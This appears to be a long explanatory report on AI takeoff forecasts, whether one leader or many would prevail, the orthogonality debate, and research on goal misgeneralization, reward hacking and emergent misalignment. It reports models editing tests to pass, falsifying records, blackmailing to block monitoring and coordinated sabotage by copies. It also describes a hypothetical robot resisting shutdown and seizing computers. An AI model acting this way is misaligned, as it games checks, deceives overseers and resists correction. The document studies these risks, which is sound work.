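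A calculation based on METR's two central figures suggests that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. On benchmarks, however, AI has fallen behind the scenario. If both findings are right, a given level of benchmark ability helps researchers more than *AI 2027* assumed. Otherwise, one of METR's figures may be too high.

They then extend the trend in several ways:

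- If researchers' reports of how much AI speeds them up keep rising exponentially, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in mid-2028.
- Anthropic has published a graph of how many of its research tasks AI does at each level of automation, and extending it gives late 2027.
- A straight-line forecast of AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027.
- Their full simulation gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the runs in which AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. The date moves later if they also require a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

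The last method keeps only the model runs that fit the new evidence. But before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The February date therefore comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model, and a surprise that large may mean the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion.

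The four methods are also not independent, since several of them depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic's staff say about themselves. The 1.7 figure is uncertain too. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, then METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for overall progress puts AI's contribution anywhere from 1.24 to 2.6 times the old pace. The low end is within the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that, according to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected this year.

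### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

Other forecasters still disagree by decades. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Clark reluctantly concluded from public information that AI would probably be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Three weeks after METR's report, Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), in which the researcher Ege Erdil thought an intelligence explosion that soon was unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records).

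| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI research with no humans involved | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | An explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
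| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Superforecasters | April and May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047 |
| AI experts | April and May 2026 | The same | Median of 2050 |

Some of the gap exists because the milestones differ. A company could automate its own research years before AI surpassed good professionals in every occupation, including those where little data exists or where results take years to judge. The panel also answered six months before METR published its report, and the panel's dates assume that the milestone will be reached this century.

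But Erdil and the AI Futures Project do disagree, since Erdil gives a similar milestone a lower probability even with a deadline a year later. Someone who thinks faster research will quickly improve every other ability should make a forecast closer to Kokotajlo's. METR's results on judgement give some reason to favour Erdil's forecast, at least for now.

### What to watch in 2027

AECI, the index that showed Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, will be slow to show whether the pace keeps rising. If the pace stays at twice the old rate until October 2027, the year will bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If it doubles again over the year, to four times the old rate, the year will bring about 2.9 years' worth. The uncertainty around METR's last one-year estimate was almost as large as the difference between these two outcomes. Models are also nearing the maximum scores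 on AECI's benchmarks, so a flatter line could mean either that progress has slowed or that the benchmarks have too few hard questions left.

In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised data, put growth in AI models' time horizon at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. According to the post, growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute and companies could no longer increase it so quickly. If progress at Anthropic slows for this reason, nostalgebraist's explanation will look better than METR's. A return to the pre-2024 pace would favour a gradual transition.

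Useful evaluations designed by AI would be evidence for a sudden transition, because they would mean that AI was gaining the judgement it now lacks. Shorter gaps between the dates when employees first get each new model would also be evidence, since in Ord's analysis generation time is the main limit on how fast the loop can run. Launch dates are a poor substitute, because a company can use a model internally for months before announcing it. If Google's and OpenAI's own indexes began to rise faster without a new training method to explain it, Anthropic's doubling would be harder to dismiss as one company catching up.

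A single model far above every earlier trend would instead be evidence for Yudkowsky's kind of jump, and it could appear without a feedback loop.

Hiring may be the easiest sign for outsiders to follow. One Anthropic researcher thought new staff had sped up the company's work more than anything else had. A company with a superhuman AI researcher would have little reason to hire more human researchers. If the leading companies are still competing to hire them at the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project's forecast was probably wrong.

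## One leader or many

If AI progress speeds up at one company, its rivals might speed up a few months later or never catch up. A takeoff could end with one actor or system in control (a *unipolar* outcome) or with several that hold real power (a *multipolar* outcome). Which outcome occurs depends on how far ahead the leader is when progress accelerates and how much of its work others can copy.

### What a three-month lead is worth

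Suppose two AI companies improve their models along the same path, with one three months behind the other. The leader keeps its discoveries private, neither company can hold the other back, and the pace of progress changes little over any three months. The gap in ability is then the progress the leader made in the last three months. If progress becomes twice as fast, that gap equals six months of progress at the old pace, and if it becomes ten times as fast, the gap equals 30 months.

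The time horizon roughly illustrates this. At its recent doubling time of 131 days, it becomes about 1.6 times as long after three months of ordinary progress and about 125 times as long after 30 months. With a lead worth 30 months of ordinary progress, the leader's AI could do about six months' work unaided when the follower's could do a day's. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely for this reason.

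But the follower is still only three months behind. Daniel Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could come to dominate even in a gradual takeoff. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew a central step of that argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared the case where 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public sources to a race in which a strong wind pushes both cars. The distance between them grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

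The table shows the results for a three-month lead when the pace of progress rises tenfold. As in Kokotajlo's model, each company progresses in proportion to the ideas it can use. A fixed share of that progress comes from private discoveries and the rest from ideas both companies have.

| Share of progress from private discoveries | Leader's advantage, in ordinary progress | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level |
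|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 months | 3 months |
| 50% | 9.5 months | 4 weeks |
| 10% | 3.8 months | 11 days |
| 0% | 3 months | 9 days |

Some of the ways ideas reach rivals work less well when progress is fast. An engineer who changes employers brings what they knew on their last day. If they start the new job three months later and progress is ten times faster than before, their knowledge is as outdated as it would have been after 30 months at the old pace. Rivals can also train their own models on answers from the leader's models, but only once the leader has released those models.

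Stealing a copy of the leader's newest model would be quicker, and would close the gap at once if the thief had enough compute to run it. Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, for anyone to download and run. Shared suppliers also keep companies closer together, since a chip maker that sells to all of them helps them all when it makes a better chip. And a rival may have the same idea. British government cryptographers discovered the main methods of public-key encryption in the early 1970s and kept them secret, but academics discovered them independently and published them by the end of the decade.

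A leader can try to keep all its innovations private, but Kokotajlo notes that it would then lose the income from selling them, and a rival that did sell might outgrow it. On the other hand, a known leader attracts staff and investors more easily, and may be able to lobby for rules that hold competitors back.

### Bostrom's argument for a decisive strategic advantage

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the first project to build a superintelligence would probably have one. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) summarised the argument for a reading group and added objections.

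Bostrom looks at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union, including those for the atomic bomb and human spaceflight, in which the runner-up was one month to five years behind. If takeoff lasted days, the leader would therefore almost certainly finish before anyone else began. If it lasted decades, several projects would go through it together.

A takeoff lasting about a year could produce one leader or several. In Bostrom's example, AI needs nine months to get from human level to the point where it drives its own improvement, and three more months to become a superintelligence. When a project with a six-month lead reaches superintelligence, its rival is still three months short of the point where AI drives its own improvement. But the rival will finish six months later unless somebody stops it, so the leader has only that long to turn its lead into permanent control.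 The example assumes that the rival learns nothing useful from the leader in the meantime.

Bostrom's argument therefore also depends on superintelligence being powerful enough to stop rivals in time, perhaps through hacking, new weapons or mass persuasion. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano doubted that a small group could manage this, because a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. This objection has weakened as AI companies have grown, because by the same arithmetic a company that spends $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase in productivity.

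Christiano also thought that a government would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to lose a war against it. Kokotajlo replied that the company wouldn't need to fight. It might use its AI to gain control of the government through lobbying and activism, or the AI might already control the company.

Kokotajlo guessed that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead in technology has been enough to dominate everyone else. If the amount of progress matters rather than the time, a three-month lead matches a 30-year lead only when progress is 120 times as fast as it was over that period, and a one-year lead only when it is 30 times as fast. Both figures assume that the leader shares nothing. They also treat a year of AI progress like a year of progress in technology generally, which could be wrong in either direction. AI has lately advanced much faster than most technologies,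 but better software doesn't immediately produce better factories or weapons.

The last premise is that the leader would use its advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but did not take over the world. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would have fewer reasons to hold back. A single AI would have no partners who might later push it out, a risk people face when they seize power together. With a large enough lead, it could also take over with little loss, whereas a nuclear war would have been devastating even for the winner. The premise still depends on the AI's goals, which its lead doesn't determine.

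*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. A democratic world republic whose citizens pursue very different goals could also be one, so a world with one leader may still contain many agents.

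### One project or a whole economy

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts from Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 exchange. They disagreed mainly about whether improvements to AI would stay inside the project that made them.

Yudkowsky expected an AI's improvements to stay with the AI that made them. He argued that if two AIs saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of it, and their thoughts would effectively be in different languages, even if they ran the same code. Passing knowledge between AIs with different designs would be harder still. An AI could improve its own code much more easily than it could sell the improvement to another AI, so its gains would build on one another. By Hanson's account, Yudkowsky thought a single AI might go from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world within a few weeks.

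Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was the team led by computer scientist Douglas Engelbart. The team set out to build tools that would help them build better ones, and in 1968 they showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Yet they lost most of their funding in the early 1970s and never pulled ahead of anyone. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He expected AI developers to settle on common standards and trade improvements, so that the whole AI sector might grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead.

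Hanson traced the dispute to how much depends on AI's architecture, its basic design, and how much on its content, the mass of detailed knowledge it contains. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it about a millionfold. Hanson thought even this would be nowhere near enough for one project to overtake the world, and he saw no evidence that that many such insights remained to be found.

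Later developments favour Hanson on content. Language models get most of their ability from a huge amount of human writing, and the leading developers use variations on the same basic design. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that nobody could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new AI system. Today anyone can download a trained model and build on it. But Yudkowsky was partly right that skills are hard to trade. Developers still can't easily move a single skill from one model to another with a different design, so they usually have to train the second model on examples of the skill.

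Yudkowsky was also right about generality. He doubted that AI could match people at a job like biology research without being able to learn many other jobs, and each leading model now does mathematics, programming and translation with one set of weights. The debate remains open because he expected one project to get far ahead of the others only after AI was doing most of the work of improving itself, which it does not yet do.

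He also objected that Hanson had defended the easier claim, because AIs could together far surpass humans even if no AI got far ahead of the others. Hanson answered that AIs would still need the institutions that keep peace among them, and could not easily exterminate humans without damaging those institutions.

The engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether advanced AI has to consist of agents. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a large collection of AI services, each of which does a limited task and then stops. One might design chips, another might test software, and others might develop new services on request. Together they could do everything a superintelligence could do, including AI research, although no single system would have long-term goals. The feedback loop would then run through an industry of many tools and developers, much as Hanson expected.

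Companies already use AI this way when they ask a model to translate a document or find a bug. But they also give agents long projects to complete alone, since stopping for human approval at each step takes time. One general model can do both, so whether Drexler's picture holds now depends less on what developers build than on how people use it.

### How close the leaders are in late 2026

The top three companies are close, at least in their public models. On October 28, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out twelve days later and took the lead. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, and Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). As a coding agent, Neon performed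 about as well as Fable 5.2 at roughly half the cost per task.

This is hard to reconcile with a large lead for Anthropic. If Anthropic had progressed at twice the old pace for the past year, as METR estimated, while its rivals kept to the old pace, it would have gained a year of ordinary progress on them. The rankings show no such gain. Its rivals may have sped up too, or Anthropic may have started behind and caught up, as nostalgebraist's explanation suggests.

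Anthropic's lead might also be in models it hasn't released. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 and launched a model of the same class for general use on June 9, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The public waited about two months longer than the first outside users, and Anthropic's own staff may have had the model even earlier. If two companies' public models are equally good, but one company holds its models back for two months and the other releases them immediately, the first is two months ahead. If progress were ten times faster than before, those two months would equal 20 months at the old pace. Nobody outside the companies can measure this gap reliably.

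*Open-weight* models, whose weights are published, are further behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

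Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public test data, but by eight to ten months on those with private data. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

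The gap between countries is similar. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14.

These gaps are all far shorter than the 30 years in Kokotajlo's guess. At the old pace of progress they hardly matter strategically, because a rival can match the leader's current abilities within months. At ten times that pace, even the four-month lag of open models would equal 40 months of ordinary progress, so publishing weights would do much less to help others keep up. The small gaps of 2026 are therefore better evidence about a gradual takeoff than about a fast one.

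### Whether a thousand copies are one agent

The number of companies also may not match the number of separate powers if their AI systems don't do what the companies want. Grace points out that all the copies of one AI could together be more capable than humanity and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because they might work for different people. The copies would act as one power only if they pursued the same goals.

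Copies of a model start with identical weights, so they have the same knowledge, habits and blind spots. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and in a certain situation each has a 1% chance of sabotaging its work. If the chances are independent, about ten copies do it and the other 990 can report them. If the copies always make the same choice, which they could do without communicating or planning, there is a 99% chance that none of them does it and a 1% chance that they all do. The average number of saboteurs is ten in both cases, but in the second the company could lose its whole AI workforce at once.

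Shared errors also make copies poor at checking each other. If a reviewer misses 10% of mistakes, two independent reviewers together miss only 1%, but a second reviewer who overlooks the same mistakes as the first adds nothing. Using a different company's model helps less than one might hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their designs and developers differed.

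Copies that make similar mistakes can still have opposing goals, because each receives its own instructions and sees its own documents. If one copy negotiates for a landlord and another for the tenant, and both follow their instructions, their aims conflict even though their weights are identical.

Copies of an AI model don't automatically cooperate, even when they know they are copies. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), Olivia Long and Carter Teplica had language models play a game in which each player can add points to a shared pot or keep them. They told some models that they were playing against other AI agents, and others that they were playing against themselves. Models that were told they were playing against themselves cooperated more in some settings and less in others. The game was simple and had little at stake, so we can't infer from it what copies of a much more capable model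 would do if they could all gain by working together.

Goals can also spread from one model to the next. Ord warns that a single misaligned AI might deliberately corrupt every later AI it helps to build. The successors could then have different weights and belong to different product lines but still work towards the same goal, and counting models or companies would not reveal the connection.

Who can change the copies also matters. A company that runs a million copies on its own computers can give them all new instructions, or replace the model, in a day. Whoever controls that company, whether its managers, a government or the AI itself, could make many agents with separate tasks work toward one goal. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do this to the copies that other people run. Those copies may share every flaw of the original, but each belongs to whoever downloaded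 it.

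## Why greater intelligence need not bring human goals

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that we can't count on every sufficiently intelligent agent coming to share the goals of decent people. If they all did, it would matter much less whether one agent or a thousand ended up in control. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake.

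Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have far more of this skill than any person and use it only to count the grains of sand on a beach. There are some possible exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

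The classic argument for the thesis comes from the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Knowing which road leads to Paris doesn't make you take it unless you want to be in Paris. Similarly, a more intelligent agent knows more about how to achieve goals, but that knowledge doesn't give it any particular goal. Bostrom doesn't need Hume to be entirely right, because even if some beliefs can motivate action, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them.

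### Possible, easy to build, or likely

People use the thesis to support three different claims:

- **Possibility:** a superintelligent agent with a bizarre or harmful goal could exist.
- **Ease:** developers could build such an agent about as easily as one that shares human values.
- **Likelihood:** current training methods will probably produce one.

Hume's argument shows only that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal. It doesn't show which goals such agents are likely to have. Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence whatever goal we choose.

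*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the case for AI risk shifts from claiming that a highly intelligent AI could have goals unlike ours to a much stronger claim, which makes hostile AI look more probable than the argument warrants. That criticism seems fair, but experiments with trained systems can also support the claim that such goals are likely.

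Bostrom also claims that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. This was plausible when people imagined programmers writing an AI's goal by hand, because a programmer can define a count in a few lines and nobody knows how to define human welfare. But language models learn from human writing, so today it would probably be harder to train a model that cares only about counting sand than one that at least behaves as if it cares about people.

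### Müller and Cannon's two senses of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the usual case for AI risk is invalid. Its two premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think that "intelligence" means something different in each.

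In the premise about control, "intelligence" means *general intelligence*, the full range of human mental abilities taken much further. In the orthogonality thesis, it means *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. People can question and change their goals, so an AI with all our abilities should be able to do the same. An AI with purely instrumental intelligence might never question its goal, but it might also be unable to think about anything outside its task, just as AlphaGo can't think about anything except Go.

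Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. People who worry about AI expect such a system to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they don't expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that the system would realise the first two things but not the third.

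Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider all these thoughts but would have no reason to accept some of them. If "important" means whatever helps it win, nothing is more important than winning. If "wrong" means breaking the Ten Commandments, the machine can correctly work out that killing everyone is wrong and still do it, just as a historian can know what a religion forbids without obeying it.

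The machine also has to judge any change to its goal by its current goal, because it has no other standard. Switching from Go to protecting ecosystems would usually mean fewer wins at Go, so the machine would decline. The mathematician Olle Häggström allows for exceptions, such as when a more powerful AI might promise it a great many wins in return for switching.

This is a good answer for a machine with one clear goal, but current AI systems don't have one. Nobody writes a final goal into a language model, and its tendencies can be as mixed as a person's. Müller and Cannon's comparison with humans therefore fits a language model better than it fits their Go player. But a system with mixed aims could also settle on bad ones. Häggström describes an intermediate possibility, suggested by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which reflection leads an agent to one of several stable goals, depending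 on where it starts. The tendencies a system gets from training would then matter a great deal.

(Müller and Cannon don't conclude that AI is safe. They think highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.)

### Whether a superintelligence would discover morality

Häggström points out that for a superintelligence to discover what is right and act on it, three things must be true. Objective moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover them, and knowing them must be enough to make it act accordingly. Philosophers dispute all three. If the first has a probability of 60%, and each of the others has a probability of 60% given the ones before it, the probability that all three are true is about 22%.

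Bostrom adds that even if moral facts motivated every fully rational agent, they might not motivate every intelligent one, because an agent could be very good at planning but lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp them.

Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold, but admits that his reply to Müller and Cannon is partly circular. In it, he assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable goal unrelated to morality, which someone who believes in motivating moral truths would deny.

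Even a moral superintelligence might not be safe for us. Suppose morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are surely not the most efficient way to turn matter into pleasure, so the machine would have a moral reason to replace us with something better at it.

### Whether human data brings human values

Language models might absorb human values as they learn from human writing. Bostrom similarly allowed that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the original person's motives.

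A model that predicts text has to predict what villains say as well as what heroes say. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, describe an account in which a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them, a helpful assistant. The other characters don't necessarily disappear. Costa and Vicente cite Wang and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity inside a model that appears when it reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the model behave worse.

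Training on human data makes an AI whose only goal is to count grains of sand less likely, which weakens the claim that simple goals are easier to give an AI than human ones. It doesn't guarantee good values, since people also write about revenge, fraud and conquest. Later training on scored tasks also strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, whether or not people would approve of it.

### Learning the wrong rule

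*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. It can arise even when the reward is exactly right, if a different goal would have earned the same reward throughout training.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

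Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. To find out what the agent was pursuing, they also let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept going right in all 114 trials, so it wasn't trying to reach the wall either.

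In another test, researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, even though nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape.

The problem in CoinRun was easy to fix. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level. But a developer has to know which features to vary, and that is much harder when the task is running a company. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states formally that if two substantially different goals fit the training environment equally well, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. The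 result doesn't give a probability, so it is better evidence that wrong goals are possible than that they are likely.

### Rewards for looking successful

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score without doing the task, which is possible because the reward is faulty. It differs from goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is correct but the system scores poorly on it once the setting changes.

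Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task in which they could measure cheating exactly. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 26 from 3, 5 and 7 by writing 3 × 7 + 5. It can edit both its answer file and the file that tests the answer, so it can cheat by making the test always report success. Training rewarded the model for passing the test, while the researchers separately checked the arithmetic.

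When the researchers trained eight models this way, only two learned to cheat. They then took models that hadn't learned to cheat and trained them on about 15,600 worked solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before repeating the reward training. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as is common practice, and about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. After the repeated reward training, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated in 96% of its attempts.

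The cheating also spread to other programming problems. Among this model's solutions to these that passed the visible tests, the share that were cheats rose from 3% to 38%. Models cheated differently there, by writing the expected answers directly into their code. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit tests, rather than one trick. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before training, the model hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the original problems honestly.

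Developers find similar behaviour in their own training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a new model, describes agents whose task was to repair software. Some installed a newer version of the program, in which the fault was already fixed, and read the answer there.

A model that cheats on tests may not have cheating as a final goal. Khalifa and colleagues point out that a model can hack its reward by exploiting a loophole, without any hidden agenda. Reward hacking becomes more worrying if learning to cheat changes how the model behaves in situations unrelated to tests.

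### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of programming tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model gave dangerous medical advice, praised Nazis and expressed a desire to take over the world. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

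The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting, but only 6% were misaligned on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Costa and Vicente repeated the experiment on four models, with secure code as a comparison. Another model scored the answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

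| Model | Before the extra training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 89 | 84 | 54 |

Insecure code did much more damage than secure code in every case, though even secure code lowered the scores of the two Qwen models.

Smaller models seem less susceptible to emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models twice each, with different random settings, and only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed it both times. It also appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of the model's skill at writing insecure code. The researchers conclude that developers can avoid emergent misalignment with good training practice.

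That conclusion depends on detecting the problem, and a developer who runs only the standard test can miss it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, a mix that could arise by accident in real training. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22% when the researchers asked it to put its answers in a template that looked like computer code.

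In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) connect this effect to reward hacking. They gave a model programming problems with faulty tests, so that it learned to cheat. In later tests, it was more willing to frame a colleague, or to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system from being introduced. But when the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model cheated just as much and ended up about as well behaved as models that had never learned to cheat. They note that another team found no benefit from this method. The broader change therefore seems to come partly from what cheating implies about the kind of assistant that does it.

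Arun Jose and Julian Stastny then tried to teach the same lesson in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as acceptable. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. A model's stated beliefs may therefore be a poor guide to how further training will change it.

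Researchers still disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but that this apparent effect was largely an artefact of response lengths in the training data. All these experiments also measure what models say or do in short tests, and a model that gives a nasty answer may not pursue a nasty goal for months. They are good evidence that training can change a model in ways its developers didn't intend, but much weaker evidence that it will produce a superintelligence with a stable goal of its own.

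### Why agents end up with different aims

Developers choose different data, rewards and rules, so their models start out different. The same training can also affect models differently. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1-8B was trained on the same cheating examples as Qwen2.5-7B but hardly ever cheated. Chance matters too. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned in one training run but not in the other, although only the random settings had changed.

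Two models can also be equally misaligned overall but misbehave in different ways. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour often had very different rates of each kind.

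The order of training may matter too, since companies train models in several stages with different rewards. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether one can predict an agent's behaviour from its training history, which little earlier research had studied. It covers agents from more than 100 training sequences, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

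Owners add more differences after a model's release. They can train an open-weight model further, and they give their agents instructions, as the landlord and the tenant do when their agents negotiate against each other. Owners usually intend these differences, unlike most of those that come from flawed training.

### A rival's agent and an agent nobody chose

Suppose two shipping companies use AI agents to bid for contracts, and one agent undercuts the other. The agents' goals conflict only because their owners' goals do. The owners can negotiate, go to court or change their agents' instructions. If the undercutting agent does what its owner wants within its developer's rules, it isn't misaligned, however much harm it does to the other company.

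Now suppose one agent has learned in training to make deliveries look punctual, so it falsifies its arrival times. Its owner never asked for this and loses customers when they find out. An agreement between the two companies wouldn't solve the problem, because neither chose the goal. They would need to detect the behaviour and retrain or replace the agent.

Real cases can fall between these two. An owner who tells an agent to raise profits without asking how may get fraud they never requested but are happy to benefit from. It helps to ask whether the owner would stop the agent if they knew what it was doing, and whether the agent would then obey. If the owner wouldn't stop it, the problem lies at least partly with the owner. If the agent wouldn't obey, people have lost control of it, whatever its owner wants.

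AI agents that work for rivals can share the same unintended goals. If two shipping companies competing for the same contracts rent the same model, both companies' agents may falsify records.

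## Why agents with different goals might all seek power

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that AI agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and continued operation. For example, an agent that plays chess and one that designs bridges both need computers to run on, and neither can work toward its goal if someone switches it off. If the claim is true, we could predict some of what a powerful AI would do without knowing its final goal.

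Words like "want" and "try" needn't imply feelings here. Salib (2026) points out in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that we can read them as metaphors, because a capable agent will act as if it had goals whether or not it has a mind.

### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's list

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes several "drives", or tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, he illustrated them with a robot that cares only about chess (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009).

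The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so it has reason to stop anyone from doing that. Extra computers would help it play better, so it has reason to break into other machines, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting people. Better software would help it in every future game. If its designers stopped it from editing its own code, it might build a second program without that restriction. It would also protect its goal, for the same reason as Häggström's Go machine. Omohundro compares the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

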